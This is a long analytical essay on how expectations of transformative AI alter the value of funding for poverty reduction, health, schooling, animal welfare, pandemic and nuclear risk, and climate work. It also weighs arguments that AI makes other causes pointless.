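Most countries that escaped poverty in the past century did it by moving people from farms into factories that made goods for export. A shirt factory could hire people with little schooling, pay them more than farming did, and move on to more complex products as they learned. Some countries now hope to go straight from farming to remote office work. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*, people who work remotely for companies in rich countries earn two to four times as much as manufacturing workers.

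In Coefficient Giving's fourth scenario, AI closes both routes. Robots make it cheap enough to sew shirts in Ohio, so companies bring production home and invest less abroad. AI takes over call centres and outsourced programming, and export earnings fall. The large young populations of South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, which economists had counted as an advantage, then reach working age with too few jobs. At the same time, governments collect less tax on wages, which weakens the health and welfare systems that depend on it.

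Development economists doubted that poor countries could keep relying on manufacturing for growth long before AI became a common worry. A blog post from the Center for Global Development describes the economist Dani Rodrik's view that manufacturing no longer works as a general strategy, because modern factories need too much capital and skill to employ as many surplus workers as they once did. Vietnam, Bangladesh and parts of East Africa might use it for another generation. Over the next decade, 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will reach working age, and only about 420 million can expect to find a job. AI did not cause this shortfall of about 800 million jobs, but it could make it worse.

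The evidence on remote services is mixed. One large freelance platform reported that the number of jobs clients outsourced to developing countries fell 39 percent in 2025. In South Asia, generative AI has cut monthly job listings by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace. But the World Bank also cites some studies that found no measurable effect on outsourcing and others that found AI increased it by making workers more productive.

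A study of 5,179 customer service agents, most of them outside the United States, suggests why the results conflict. With an AI assistant, the agents resolved 14 percent more problems, and the least experienced resolved 34 percent more. A company with a fixed number of complaints could manage with 12 percent fewer agents, but if better service attracted more customers, it might hire more agents instead. We can't infer from either outcome what would happen once an AI system could do the whole job, which is the case that matters for transformative AI.

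On present technology, 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones. But those few jobs matter more than their number suggests. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) found that nearly all the value from using AI in developing economies arises in a small group of professionals. The people who gain most from AI as an assistant are therefore also those it could most easily replace. The ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, studied 135 countries with the World Bank and warned that many developing countries may feel the disruption before they see the benefits.

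The low figure also depends on AI being limited to office work. In the scenario the World Bank considers most likely, AI could do or assist with the work of about a quarter of employed people in LMICs by 2035. If it spreads to manual work on farms and in factories, the share rises to more than half. A funder who expects transformative AI should plan around the higher figure, although employers may not find it worthwhile to automate jobs where wages are very low, even if they can.

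How much tax revenue a country could lose to AI depends on whose jobs it replaces. In most developing countries, up to 80 percent of workers are informal, with no contract, benefits or payroll tax. In a hypothetical country of 100 workers, 80 are informal, 15 have ordinary formal jobs, and five do office work for foreign companies at three times the ordinary formal wage. If AI replaces those five, the country loses 5 percent of its jobs but half of its payroll tax. Total revenue would fall by less, because poor countries rely heavily on sales taxes and customs duties. But a health insurance scheme that depends on payroll contributions would lose much of its funding.

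Coefficient Giving would therefore consider paying for 12 to 18 months of research on how countries with weak tax administration could tax sales, digital services and capital instead. It also suggests measuring AI's effects on outsourcing jobs every quarter, developing specific growth strategies for countries that can no longer grow in the usual way, and helping a government redesign its cash transfers to cope with sudden unemployment.

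The Center for Global Development post recommends something similar for reasons unrelated to AI. Taxing formal jobs to pay for benefits makes employers reluctant to create those jobs, so governments should fund health care and pensions from general taxation and let workers keep their coverage when they change jobs. Brazil's Bolsa Família programme already pays tax-funded benefits to informal workers on a large scale, and Rwanda has nearly universal health insurance. The obstacle is political, because public-sector unions, formal workers and the officials who run the present schemes stand to lose, while the informal majority is poorly organised.

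This reform helps whichever forecast is right, which makes it attractive to a funder who is unsure about AI. But it only partly answers Coefficient Giving's scenario. If most of the profits from automated work go to companies in California, a government in Nairobi will have less to tax at home, however well it designs its tax system.

Rethink Priorities warns of a political danger that tax reform would not address. Rulers who depend on their people's work have a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and workers can bargain for better government by withholding their labour. Automation weakens both that incentive and workers' bargaining power, while AI surveillance makes protest riskier. The minerals used in AI hardware could add to the problem, since they give rulers in places like the Democratic Republic of the Congo an income that doesn't depend on a productive population. AI that improves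 tax collection could pay for clinics in a well-governed country and for secret police in a badly governed one. Rethink Priorities therefore advises funders to back such tools only where a government has shown that it wants to use them well.

Rethink Priorities concludes that AI looks most useful against disease, heat and poor harvests, which may not be what keeps countries poor in the long run. This need not concern a funder who wants fewer children to die of malaria, but it suggests that trade and government may deserve more attention than new medicines from a funder who wants Malawi to become as rich as Malaysia. The analysis doesn't cover superintelligence, and the World Bank's analysis treats AI as a successor to electricity and the internet, so both are better evidence about gradual change over the next ten years than about explosive growth or a century of medical progress in a decade.

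### Which programmes need the future to resemble the past?

Funders of familiar programmes can ask when each programme's benefit arrives and what has to stay the same until then. The ratings below are based on reasoning about these questions, not on any study.

| Programme | When most of the benefit arrives | What has to stay roughly the same | Dependence on a familiar future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | From the first night, for two or three years | Mosquitoes still spread malaria | Low |
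| Existing childhood vaccines | Within months, for years afterwards | The diseases still circulate | Low |
| Cash transfers | At once, with some later gains | Local markets have food and goods to sell | Low |
| Basic reading and arithmetic | Over several decades | People still gain from being able to read and count | Moderate |
| Deworming | Ten to fifty years later, as higher wages | Employers pay more for people who were healthier children | High |
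| Training for office work | Over a career | Employers still hire people for those jobs | Very high |
| Growth policy | Over ten to thirty years | Countries can still grow by exporting goods or services | Very high |

Bed nets and existing vaccines score well because they prevent deaths soon, and the earlier calculation showed that saving a life keeps most of its value even under short timelines. A ten-year project to develop a new vaccine might finish after AI has produced something better, or it might depend on the trial sites that AI makes more valuable. Funders of vaccine development should therefore put more money into testing and delivery than into laboratory discovery, which AI is more likely to overtake.

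How much AI changes the value of cash transfers depends on how people use the money. A family that buys food benefits this week whatever happens to the economy, while the benefit of buying a sewing machine depends on the future price of clothes. Donors who give cash also don't need to predict what people will lack. Cash would be worth more if AI destroyed jobs, and a cash charity's lists of names and phone numbers could one day help to distribute a much larger sum.

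Among the well-known health programmes, the case for deworming weakens the most, because it depends so heavily on treated children earning more as adults. A charity could still justify deworming by the children's better health now, but that benefit counts for much less in GiveWell's estimates.

AI's effect on the case for schooling is harder to predict. More than half of children in LMICs can't read and understand a simple text by the end of primary school. The Center for Global Development post argues that nobody knows which advanced skills will still pay, but that everyone will need literacy and numeracy. This seems likely, but voice services make the need for literacy less certain. The World Bank describes one called Ask Viamo Anything, which answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so users don't need to read. If such services become good and cheap, farmers will have less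 need for literacy to get advice, though they may still need it to check that advice.

Growth policy work could lose the most value because of AI, and perhaps gain the most. A ten-year effort to help a country build an outsourcing industry could be worthless if AI does the work by 2032. But the same economists could advise the country on taxing AI services or attracting chip assembly, which might matter more than anything they would have done without AI. China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand already export large quantities of the goods that AI systems need. A forecast of transformative AI gives funders a reason to stop paying for plans that assume the 2040s will resemble the 1990s, but not a reason to leave this field.

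Strengthening a country's health system falls between these groups. Besides the agencies for comparing treatments, the Center for Global Development's post on health partnerships proposes giving $2.5 billion a year directly to the health budgets of six to ten poor countries. At an estimated $200 per year of healthy life, this would save about 12.5 million years of healthy life annually. The post concedes that bed nets are cheaper, but argues that health systems keep producing benefits after the donors leave.

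Short timelines weaken that argument, since many of the later benefits would fall after a transition, but they strengthen the same post's argument about flexibility. If a donor reserves all its malaria money for vaccines and genetically modified mosquitoes turn out to work better, the money is committed to the less effective option. The faster medicine changes, the more often this will happen. A donor could get some of the same flexibility more cheaply by buying nets now and avoiding ten-year commitments to any one product.

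### What the tutoring trials can and cannot show

The trials of Microsoft Copilot in Nigeria and the maths tutor Rori in Ghana are among the best evidence on what AI can do for poor children. Pupils used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week, at about $5 per pupil.

The World Bank reports both results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. The effect in Ghana was 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 64th percentile. In Nigeria it was smaller, at 0.31 on the researchers' test and 0.21 on the third-term exam. The usual figures put Nigeria ahead, with two years of learning against about one in Ghana, because they were converted to years in different ways. At the World Bank's rate, one standard deviation equals at least 4.7 years of ordinary schooling in low- and middle-income countries, so the gains come to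 about 1.5 years in Nigeria and 1.7 in Ghana.

Later evidence suggests a smaller effect. A 2026 review combined 17 estimates from six studies in five countries, and the results from Ghana and Nigeria were among the four largest. On average, 30 sessions with an AI tutor raised scores by 0.12 standard deviations, or a little over half a year of schooling at the same rate. That is still a good result for a cheap programme, but the World Bank cautions that small pilot studies may overstate the average effect.

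In a trial in Turkey, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did better while they had it, but after the researchers took it away, they did worse than students who had never used one. Many had let the chatbot do the work for them, and a version with safeguards against this largely avoided the harm. The most successful programmes have kept teachers closely involved, so they don't show that AI can replace a school.

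There is much less evidence for health care tools. Reviewers looked at nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health and found only 17 that tested a tool for frontline staff in a low-resource setting and measured its effect on patients' health, their care or the cost of that care. Results also vary with local conditions. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays was cheaper and more accurate than radiologists. In mobile clinics in Nigeria, adding such software to symptom checks found only eight more cases and raised costs considerably.

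Trials like these can help an education or health funder choose which tool to buy. They reveal little about a transformed economy, because the two groups they compare live in the same one. A Ghanaian girl whose maths improves with Rori may hope to become a bookkeeper in 2035. The extra maths may raise her pay for decades if companies still employ bookkeepers, but it may add very little if AI does that work. Her test score is the same in both cases. A longer trial could show whether she remembers the maths, but not what it will be worth in an economy that doesn't exist yet.

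The forecast may not change the decision about Rori, because the programme costs little and finishes soon. Suppose the extra learning is worth $100 to a pupil in an ordinary future and nothing in a transformed one. Even with an 80 percent chance of transformation, the learning is worth $20 on average, four times the programme's cost per pupil.

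## What would change for animal welfare and for other catastrophic risks?

A forecast of transformative AI weakens the case for deworming because deworming's benefits take so long to arrive. Timing matters for farmed animal work too, but AI could also end factory farming or greatly expand it, and laws and attitudes that campaigners can influence now may affect which happens. AI may increase the danger of pandemics and nuclear war, which would make some of the work against them more valuable.

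Campaigners who hope to end factory farming by 2100 can no longer count on decades of slow progress, because transformative AI may arrive soon. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* lists what they could do instead. They could focus on helping animals within a few years, prepare for specific changes AI might bring, or try to make AI systems and the people who control them care more about animals. They could also save money and build expertise for later, or leave the field to work on AI safety or the welfare of AI systems. The best choice depends largely on how AI would change farming.

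### If AI makes meat without animals cheap

Cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells without raising and killing an animal, could in theory end factory farming by undercutting it on price. In *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?*, Hazo noted that companies sold it only in tiny quantities and that nobody made it on an industrial scale, and concluded that under short AI timelines it would not take a noticeable share of the meat market before the AI transition. But *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* predicts that AI will speed up the research, perhaps enough to make cultivated meat much cheaper than ordinary meat within a few years.

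These predictions conflict, but both weaken the case for funding laboratory research. If Hazo is right, the benefits of the research will come too late, and if the other essay is right, AI will soon do the same research for far less money.

AI affects the value of policy work differently from that of laboratory research. Suppose cultivated meat will replace factory farming only if the science succeeds, governments allow its sale and people are willing to eat it. In this invented example, legal approval and public acceptance each have a 50 percent chance, and scientific success has a 20 percent chance without AI and a 90 percent chance with it. A laboratory grant raises the chance of scientific success by 5 percentage points without AI, but by only half a point with it, because success is already likely. A policy grant of the same size raises the chance of legal approval by 5 points either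 way.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that cultivated meat replaces factory farming | 5% | 22.5% |
| Increase from the laboratory grant | 1.25 points | 0.125 points |
| Increase from the policy grant | 0.5 points | 2.25 points |

If AI doesn't speed up the science, the laboratory grant does two and a half times as much good as the policy grant, but if it does, the policy grant does 18 times as much good as the laboratory grant. A funder who is unsure should prefer the policy grant if the chance of a speedup is above about 26 percent. Even with the speedup, factory farming survives in more than three quarters of cases, because two obstacles remain after the science succeeds.

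The essay on advocates' responses suggests moving campaigns from diet change and welfare reform towards acceptance of cultivated meat. It quotes Benjamin Hilton, who recommends making sure the meat meets religious dietary rules and preventing a possible EU-wide ban, which could last for decades.

One commenter on *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* thought cultivated meat factories might follow within a couple of years, because AI could design an efficient process from the start and investors enriched by AI could pay for many plants at once. Rethink Priorities replied that building capacity was a weak obstacle, but expected laws and habits to hold people back. It suggested that richer people would probably choose higher-welfare meat, as many affluent customers already do, but was less confident that they would switch to cultivated meat. It also accepted that habits might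 change quite fast if cultivated meat became far cheaper than ordinary meat. In that case, persuading the public would matter less, but preventing a ban would matter just as much, because people couldn't legally buy cultivated meat in shops at any price if its sale were banned.

### If AI makes factory farming cheaper

Some farmers already use cameras, sensors and software to monitor their animals, a practice the industry calls precision livestock farming. Better AI could detect disease sooner and reduce wasted feed. The animals might suffer less, but farmers could also crowd more of them into each shed and sell the meat for less. If AI reduced each chicken's suffering by a fifth and lower prices led farms to raise 50 percent more chickens, total suffering would rise by 20 percent.

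AI could also change which animals people farm. Chickens and fish turn feed into meat more efficiently than cattle do, so a system told to produce meat as cheaply as possible would probably favour them. Replacing the meat from one steer takes more than a hundred chickens. Whether a system gets that instruction depends on who controls it, and a government with a powerful farming lobby might well give it.

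This prospect is bad for a company that plans to make a plant-based burger as cheap as today's beef, because the price of beef may fall too. It also adds to the value of outlawing the most harmful techniques before farms invest in them. But new laws take years to pass, and farms usually get more years to comply. If AI-run farms last only a decade before something stranger replaces them, a ban that takes effect in year eight will do little. The best opportunities are probably where governments are already writing rules on the subject.

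### If values become hard to change

The values that people and AI systems hold during the transition could also become fixed. Companies train AI systems on human writing and on written principles, and these systems may later make many decisions about food, land and law. Governments might also adopt rules in those years that are hard to repeal. For example, a law requiring a government to buy unsold meat could keep farms running after they had lost most of their customers.

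Anyone who takes this possibility seriously should value work that reaches AI developers soon. Compassion in Machine Learning creates artificial training text to nudge models towards concern for animals, and another organisation, Sentient Futures, is working on tests of how models treat animals. Advocates can also get to know researchers at AI companies or take jobs in AI policy. According to the essay that describes these efforts, clumsy attempts could alienate the researchers, or make models so insistent about animals that the public turns against the models.

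What a company teaches today's models also may not carry over to much more powerful ones. Training methods change, and a company may drop a principle that makes its chatbot lecture customers about what they eat. Permanent rules can also do harm. For example, a ban on altering any animal's genes would stop anyone from breeding chickens that feel less pain, even though the ban might seem to protect animals.

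If values became fixed, timing would matter more in public campaigns. A schools programme that changed attitudes by 2055 would lose most of its value, because the important decisions might already have been made. A small change in attitudes by 2030 might matter more than it otherwise would, because it could last indefinitely.

### What can help animals soon enough?

If a project's effects won't last through the transition, it has to help animals before then. Hazo looked at how quickly the main kinds of animal work could do that and found the results "unpleasantly sobering". American beef cattle are slaughtered at 18 to 22 months old, so when someone gives up beef today, the cattle due for slaughter over the next year and a half already exist. Chickens raised for meat live four to six weeks, but they come from several generations of breeding flocks, which take time to shrink.

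Corporate campaigns vary more in how long they take. Converting or building a cage-free barn can take months or years. The campaigns that change the most may be the slowest, because when a huge buyer unexpectedly promises to go cage-free, the barns needed to supply it don't exist yet. Hazo expected a switch to slower-growing chicken breeds to take the longest. A commenter who works on corporate commitments replied that breeders have already built up much of the stock, so expanding it now takes a year or two.

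Installing new equipment is faster. A slaughterhouse can install a machine that makes birds unconscious before slaughter, and a hatchery can install one that identifies a chick's sex inside the egg, so the hatchery doesn't have to hatch and kill the males. A few hatcheries and slaughterhouses serve many farms, so each machine affects many animals.

To see how much these delays matter, suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that the chance of a transition is the same every year and that nothing a project does has any value after the transition. Each project below would help animals for ten years once it starts. Vasco Grilo estimated the delay for the shrimp stunner, and the other two delays are illustrative.

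| Project | Delay before it helps | Value kept, 5-year median | Value kept, 20-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stunner for a shrimp producer | 1.6 years | 43% | 80% |
| Corporate pledge on housing | 5 years | 27% | 71% |
| New food technology | 15 years | 7% | 50% |

With a median of five years until the transition, every five years of delay halves a project's value. A pledge might keep some value afterwards if the company still exists and honours it, but it would be rash to count on that.

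Short timelines can also change which of two projects is better without making either more valuable. In the comments on Hazo's post, Ben West suggested that tactics that only delay a new farm might become relatively more attractive. He compared sparing five animals a year for ten years with sparing four a year indefinitely. If farming lasts another 20 years, the permanent project spares 80 animals and the temporary one spares 50, but if farming ends in ten years, the permanent project spares only 40.

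### The case of shrimp

Farms commonly kill shrimp by letting them suffocate in air or by putting them in ice slurry. The charity Shrimp Welfare Project gives producers electrical stunners, which are meant to make the shrimp unconscious before slaughter. It works directly with the companies that install the machines, so the benefits can start soon after an agreement.

*Cost-effectiveness of Shrimp Welfare Project's Humane Slaughter Initiative* (Grilo, 2024) estimates that a dollar helps 1,500 shrimp a year for ten years, or 15,000 in all. It values the benefit to each shrimp at 0.0426 years of healthy human life, about 16 days. That comes to 639 years of healthy human life per dollar, which is 64,300 times Grilo's estimate for GiveWell's top charities and 139 times his estimate for cage-free campaigns.

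The ten years, a figure from Open Philanthropy, are a guess at how much sooner producers adopt stunning because of the charity. Grilo assumed that this head start followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) when he estimated that the work would still be half as cost-effective if the world were certain to end in ten years. He did not show the calculation, but half is also the chance that a head start averaging ten years is shorter than ten. He therefore seems to have counted no benefit from cases where it would be longer. That is too harsh, because shrimp would still benefit in those cases until the world ended.

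In a later, simpler calculation, Grilo allowed a year from donation to agreement and seven months from agreement to a working stunner. That leaves 8.4 of the ten years, or 84 percent of the value. If benefits stop counting after five years, 34 percent remains.

Even under the harsher estimate, shrimp stunning is about 32,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, so the comparison depends on the value of a shrimp's pain rather than on AI timelines. Grilo accepts that if one weights animals by neuron count, some reasonable versions of the calculation put GiveWell's charities far ahead. A donor who doubts that shrimp feel much has no reason to fund stunners, whatever timeline they expect for AI.

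There is also some dispute about the evidence that the stunners work. In its reply to *Animal welfare has an evidence problem*, Shrimp Welfare Project cited a study by TCRS, an organisation it calls quite industry-aligned. The study found that shrimp in ice slurry alone very probably remain able to feel, and that they flipped their tails for about 30 seconds. It recommended electrical stunning followed by ice. The charity has also collected thousands of photos and videos of harvests, but says it can't publish most of them, so outsiders cannot easily check how well the machines work in ordinary use. *Beware Silver Bullets* warns that such technology attracts funders partly because it seems to suit short timelines, but that using a promising tool to reduce suffering is usually slow and messy. A donor in a hurry should therefore fund checks on the stunners as well as the stunners.

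*Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* accepts quick relief as a reasonable response but considers it less promising than the alternatives. If values become fixed, abolishing factory farming before the transition would matter far more than reducing suffering for a few years. Someone who doubts that anyone can influence what happens after the transition has good reason to prefer quick relief such as stunners.

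### Would a good future for people be good for animals?

In March 2026 the EA Forum held *AGI & Animals Debate Week* on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." Members marked their positions on a scale from disagreement to agreement. In the thread *AGI & Animals* (2026), Steven Rouk described the final vote as a slight majority against the statement. The votes clustered around mild agreement and fairly strong disagreement, and few people mostly agreed.

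The best argument in favour comes from *The future will be weirder than that*, which claims that animal farming could not survive transformative AI. A civilisation that could assemble almost any material would have no need to raise a whole chicken for its breast. Hardly anyone wants farm animals to suffer, but people accept it because it makes meat cheap. If preventing that suffering cost almost nothing, even mild concern for animals would be enough to end it.

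The best counterargument is about wild animals. Tristan Katz pointed out in the same thread that most animals are wild, so the answer should focus on them. Many die young from hunger, disease or predators. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a strategy researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, gave about a 30 percent chance that AGI would go well for animals if it went well for people. He thought the most likely way for it to go well for people was for AGI to adopt something like current human values. Most people who hold those values think it is best to leave nature alone, and cheaper technology would not change their minds. People who settled other planets might take wild ecosystems with them.

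One reply is that advanced AI could work out how to help wild animals on a large scale, which nobody knows how to do today, but somebody would have to want it to do so. The argument in favour is persuasive about farms if AI becomes as powerful as the argument requires, but wild animals so outnumber farmed ones that Eckerström Liedholm's doubts should probably count for more.

This matters to anyone who would leave animal welfare work for AI safety in order to help animals. If a good human future has a 30 percent chance of also being good for animals, then every 10 percentage points that AI safety work adds to the chance of a good human future adds only 3 points to the chance of one that is good for both. The other 7 points go to futures that are good for people but not for animals, and if those futures contain enough animal suffering, the work could leave animals worse off overall. There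 are still excellent reasons to work on AI safety for people's sake, but as a way to help animals it is a poor substitute for work on how AI treats them.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

AI could make pandemics more likely by giving more people the ability to misuse biology, and by advancing biotechnology faster than governments can respond. It could also help defenders detect outbreaks and design vaccines. If the danger grows faster than the defences, preventing a pandemic becomes more valuable, as in the earlier example of controls on ingredients for biological weapons. But the same forecast implies that slow projects have less time to produce results.

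An invented example shows both effects. Suppose an early-warning system would be ready in two years and would cut the annual risk of a catastrophic pandemic by a fifth, while a programme to clean the air in most public buildings would take 15 years and cut that risk by half. In an ordinary future the risk is 0.1 percent a year, and a funder counts the next 30 years. The warning system removes about 0.56 percentage points of risk (28 years × 0.1 × 0.2) and the clean-air programme removes about 0.75 (15 years × 0.1 × 0.5), so clean air is the better choice.

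Now suppose that AI raises the yearly risk to 0.5 percent, and that a transition in ten years makes both projects obsolete. The warning system has eight useful years and removes about 0.8 percentage points of risk, over 40 percent more than before. The clean-air programme removes none, because it isn't finished before the transition. A funder who knew only that pandemics had become more dangerous might have given more money to both.

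AI could raise the risk of nuclear war in several ways. A government that uses AI to analyse warnings of an attack may act on a false alarm before anyone has checked it. Better surveillance might enable one country to find another's hidden missiles, and the fear of losing them might make the second country quicker to fire. A state that expected AI to give a rival permanent military superiority might be tempted to attack before that happened.

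These dangers strengthen the case for work that could succeed within a few years, such as crisis hotlines and agreements that people, not AI systems, must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. They also strengthen the case for plans to feed people after a nuclear war, if those plans could be ready soon. Large cuts in nuclear arsenals would still be valuable, but they usually take many years to negotiate and carry out. A fellowship that trains students to become arms-control experts in the 2040s would lose more of its value, unless its graduates could be useful much sooner.

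### Climate change

Nothing comparable raises the value of most climate work. Data centres use a lot of electricity, which adds to emissions where it comes from fossil fuels. But carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for centuries, so much of the benefit of emitting less comes after many people expect transformative AI to arrive. By then AI might have made clean energy much cheaper or found affordable ways to remove carbon from the air, or it might have caused a catastrophe that makes the temperature in 2100 irrelevant.

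The value of helping people cope with the climate of the next twenty years depends less on what happens later. Heat warnings save lives in the first hot summer, and a grain reserve helps if extreme weather ruins harvests on several continents at once. Funders who expect AI soon may therefore want to move some money from cutting emissions to adaptation. But cutting methane also slows warming fairly soon, because methane breaks down in roughly 12 years. And some adaptation projects, such as a sea wall that takes 15 years to build, have the same problem under short timelines as the clean-air programme.

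### When AI shares a budget with other risks

A commenter on *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* proposed a similar compromise, in which funders would spend less on poverty, animal and climate projects that take a long time to produce benefits, spend more on AI, and maintain spending on nuclear war and pandemics. The commenter believed that funding for existential risks other than AI had instead fallen dramatically. Jacco's breakdown of Coefficient Giving's grants does not show such a fall, but it covers only one funder.

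Rethink Priorities pointed out in its reply that funding for pandemics could fall without anyone deciding that pandemics matter less. Suppose a foundation spends $100 million a year on existential risk, half of it on AI. It becomes more worried about AI and raises its AI spending to $80 million, but keeps the total the same. That leaves $20 million for pandemics and nuclear war instead of $50 million, although the forecast that alarmed the foundation was also a reason to spend more on them.

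## Does AI make other causes pointless, or only less important?

A forecast about AI that bears on every cause might imply that malaria charities and hen welfare campaigns should close. Some people in effective altruism seem close to thinking so. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a growing sense among prominent people and organisations that making AGI go well is all that matters in practice.

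In July 2025, Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities examined that conclusion in *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* They mostly accepted that world-changing AI is coming soon, that its effects could be very good or very bad, and that a small number of people might influence which. They disputed only the inference that this makes all other work useless or nearly useless.

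AI can displace a project by undercutting it, which lowers the project's own value, or by outweighing it, when the project keeps its value but AI work is worth more. Say a malaria grant does 100 units of good and the best AI grant does 60. If AI is likely to cure malaria soon, the malaria grant's value might fall to 40, and the funder should switch. The funder should also switch on discovering that the AI grant really does 500 units, even though the malaria grant still does 100. Evidence that AI undercuts the malaria grant would concern the future of malaria, while evidence that AI work outweighs it would concern what a dollar can achieve in AI safety. Clatterbuck and her co-author wrote about undercutting.

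### Three arguments for stopping other work

One argument is that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues human goals, will solve the other problems. In 2023 Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, compared today's tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers with hundreds of millions of AI researchers, each better than any human. Anyone who had expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should then see a good chance of one within years of AI that can do human research. (The blogger still wanted AI development to slow down, because the risk of catastrophe seemed too high.) The title of a 2025 forum post draws the practical conclusion: *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*

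A more pessimistic argument has the same conclusion. If misaligned AI kills everyone, the children saved from malaria will die too, and animal charities' victories won't last. Someone who thinks this is the default outcome might conclude that preventing it is the best way to help poor people and animals.

The third argument is that AI will change costs, laws and values so much that plans made now won't fit the world they are meant for, even if it brings neither utopia nor extinction. On this view, charities should save money, keep their options open and start again when things settle down.

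The first argument is weak against projects that help people soon. Even if AI solves everything in five years, five years of protection from malaria is worth paying for. A commenter on the essay noted that bed nets last only about three years, so buying them this year will still be worthwhile unless AI ends malaria or kills everyone within about four years. That is a much bolder prediction than AGI in four years.

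The argument is stronger against research, because AI may soon do the same research better. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* defends theoretical work on AI alignment on the grounds that even unfinished human research gives later AI researchers something to build on and helps people give them better instructions. The same could be true of a half-finished study of pain in fish. But a researcher who spends two years on that study could have spent them on other work, so the defence works best for questions that AI researchers would be slow to ask on their own.

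Clatterbuck and her co-author also replied that the argument would count against work on AI safety too, since an aligned superintelligence could solve that problem. This reply is less convincing. Nobody can rely on an aligned AI to align the first powerful AI, so some safety work has to come first.

Clatterbuck and her co-author answered the extinction argument by comparing AI with nuclear war, which could also wipe out the benefits of most other work. Few people think everyone should therefore work only on preventing nuclear war. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from AI. They rightly called this a difference of degree, and a 10 percent risk leaves most of the value of other work intact. But a hundredfold difference could justify a very large difference in spending, so the comparison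 does not rebut the claim that AI outweighs other causes.

A commenter on ScienceMon's post imagined a donor who is at least 99 percent sure that AI development will kill everyone, a view the commenter associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The donor could fund alignment research or a global moratorium on AI, or could accept death and give to charities that help people soon. The last option looks better than usual because there is no long future for other projects to improve. So pessimism favours AI work only if the pessimist thinks someone can still change the outcome. Some catastrophes would also leave people and animals alive in terrible conditions, such as a permanent dictatorship or vastly expanded factory farming. The possibility of such outcomes makes work against dictatorship and factory farming more important.

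Waiting until the effects of AI are clearer makes more sense for money than for staff. Money can sit in an account for five years, but a charity that pauses for that long loses its vets, managers and government contacts, and may have nobody left who can restart the work. Some knowledge should also keep its value. Findings about whether chickens are sentient and what makes them suffer will probably still be true after companies and governments have changed.

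Clatterbuck and her co-author went further, arguing that if you have no idea whether AI will help or hinder your project, the possibilities may cancel out and leave your present plan as the best bet. This works only if the possible gains are as large as the possible losses. A project worth 100 units that is equally likely to double in value or become worthless is still worth 100 on average. But a plan built around today's companies and laws is easier to ruin than to double in value. If such a plan starts at 100 units and is equally likely to gain 20 or lose everything, it is worth 60 on average.

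Still, that uncertainty favours quick, well-tested projects over waiting, as *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* suggests for animal work. It also affects AI safety, because the AI systems of 2030 and the laws that govern them may be very different from the ones researchers and lobbyists work on now. If disruption makes planning futile, AI safety work should wait too.

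### The premises they share

Clatterbuck and her co-author found the same structure behind all three arguments:

1. The value of the future depends on how the AI transition goes, and other causes have no significant effect of their own on it.
2. If so, the only effective thing to do is to help the transition go well.
3. Only direct work on AI, such as safety and alignment research, helps the transition go well.

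One version of the argument concludes that only direct work on AI is effective. This is too strong, since someone can think AI matters most without thinking everything else is useless. But anyone who wants every other cause to close needs a claim nearly as strong.

The first premise treats the transition as a single event, often with only two possible outcomes, utopia or extinction. Clatterbuck and her co-author thought it would more likely be a series of changes that reach different places at different times. They gave the example of research on how to build up health services in a poor country, which is probably useless if AI transforms the country next year but could be extremely effective if that takes 20 years. The slow spread of electricity and other technologies supports their view, at least for poor countries.

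They also cited Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single world government that controlled all the major weapons. None of these happened, and diplomacy and conventional weapons continued to matter. One failed forecast is limited evidence, especially since nobody would have survived to observe the first outcome. But it is a good reason to assign some probability to less dramatic futures, which is enough to reject the first premise as written.

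The second premise moves from the value of the future to the value of everything. A child who sleeps under a bed net tonight benefits before any transition, so a donor who cares mainly about people alive now can accept the first premise and reject the second. A longtermist might answer that the benefit is real but tiny compared with what is at stake in the future. That may be right, but it would show only that the net is less important, not that it is pointless.

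The third premise is the weakest. Proving that malaria work is useless would not show that AI work is useful. Clatterbuck and her co-author pointed out that people worried about AI risk had founded and funded companies that sped up AI development, so well-meant AI work can backfire. Short timelines also limit what safety money can buy. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, the AI safety community would be fairly rich in that scenario but probably unable to spend most of its resources effectively before AI automates AI research. A forecast of short timelines can therefore lower the value of an extra dollar for AI safety as well as the value of deworming.

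Work on other causes may also help the transition. Animal advocates could influence the text that companies use to train AI and the people who decide what AI is for. Networks that watch for new diseases give governments practice in cooperating, which they might need in an AI emergency. More speculatively, the essay suggests that progress on climate change could ease tensions between countries and help them cooperate on AI. The animal example is convincing because the effect is fairly direct. The climate example depends on so many steps that a funder who wants countries to cooperate on AI should probably pay for work on that cooperation directly. The essay concedes that it has not shown any of these projects to be the best way to improve the transition.

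A defender of the third premise could count all such work as AI work. MacAskill already wants effective altruism to look well beyond AI safety, to the welfare and character of AI systems and their power to persuade people. But the broader the definition of AI work, the less people would have to give up if they accepted the argument. An animal charity that tries to influence AI training, for example, would count as doing AI work and would have no reason to close.

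### Which problems could AI solve?

In place of a rule for whole causes, Clatterbuck and her co-author proposed asking four questions about each project.

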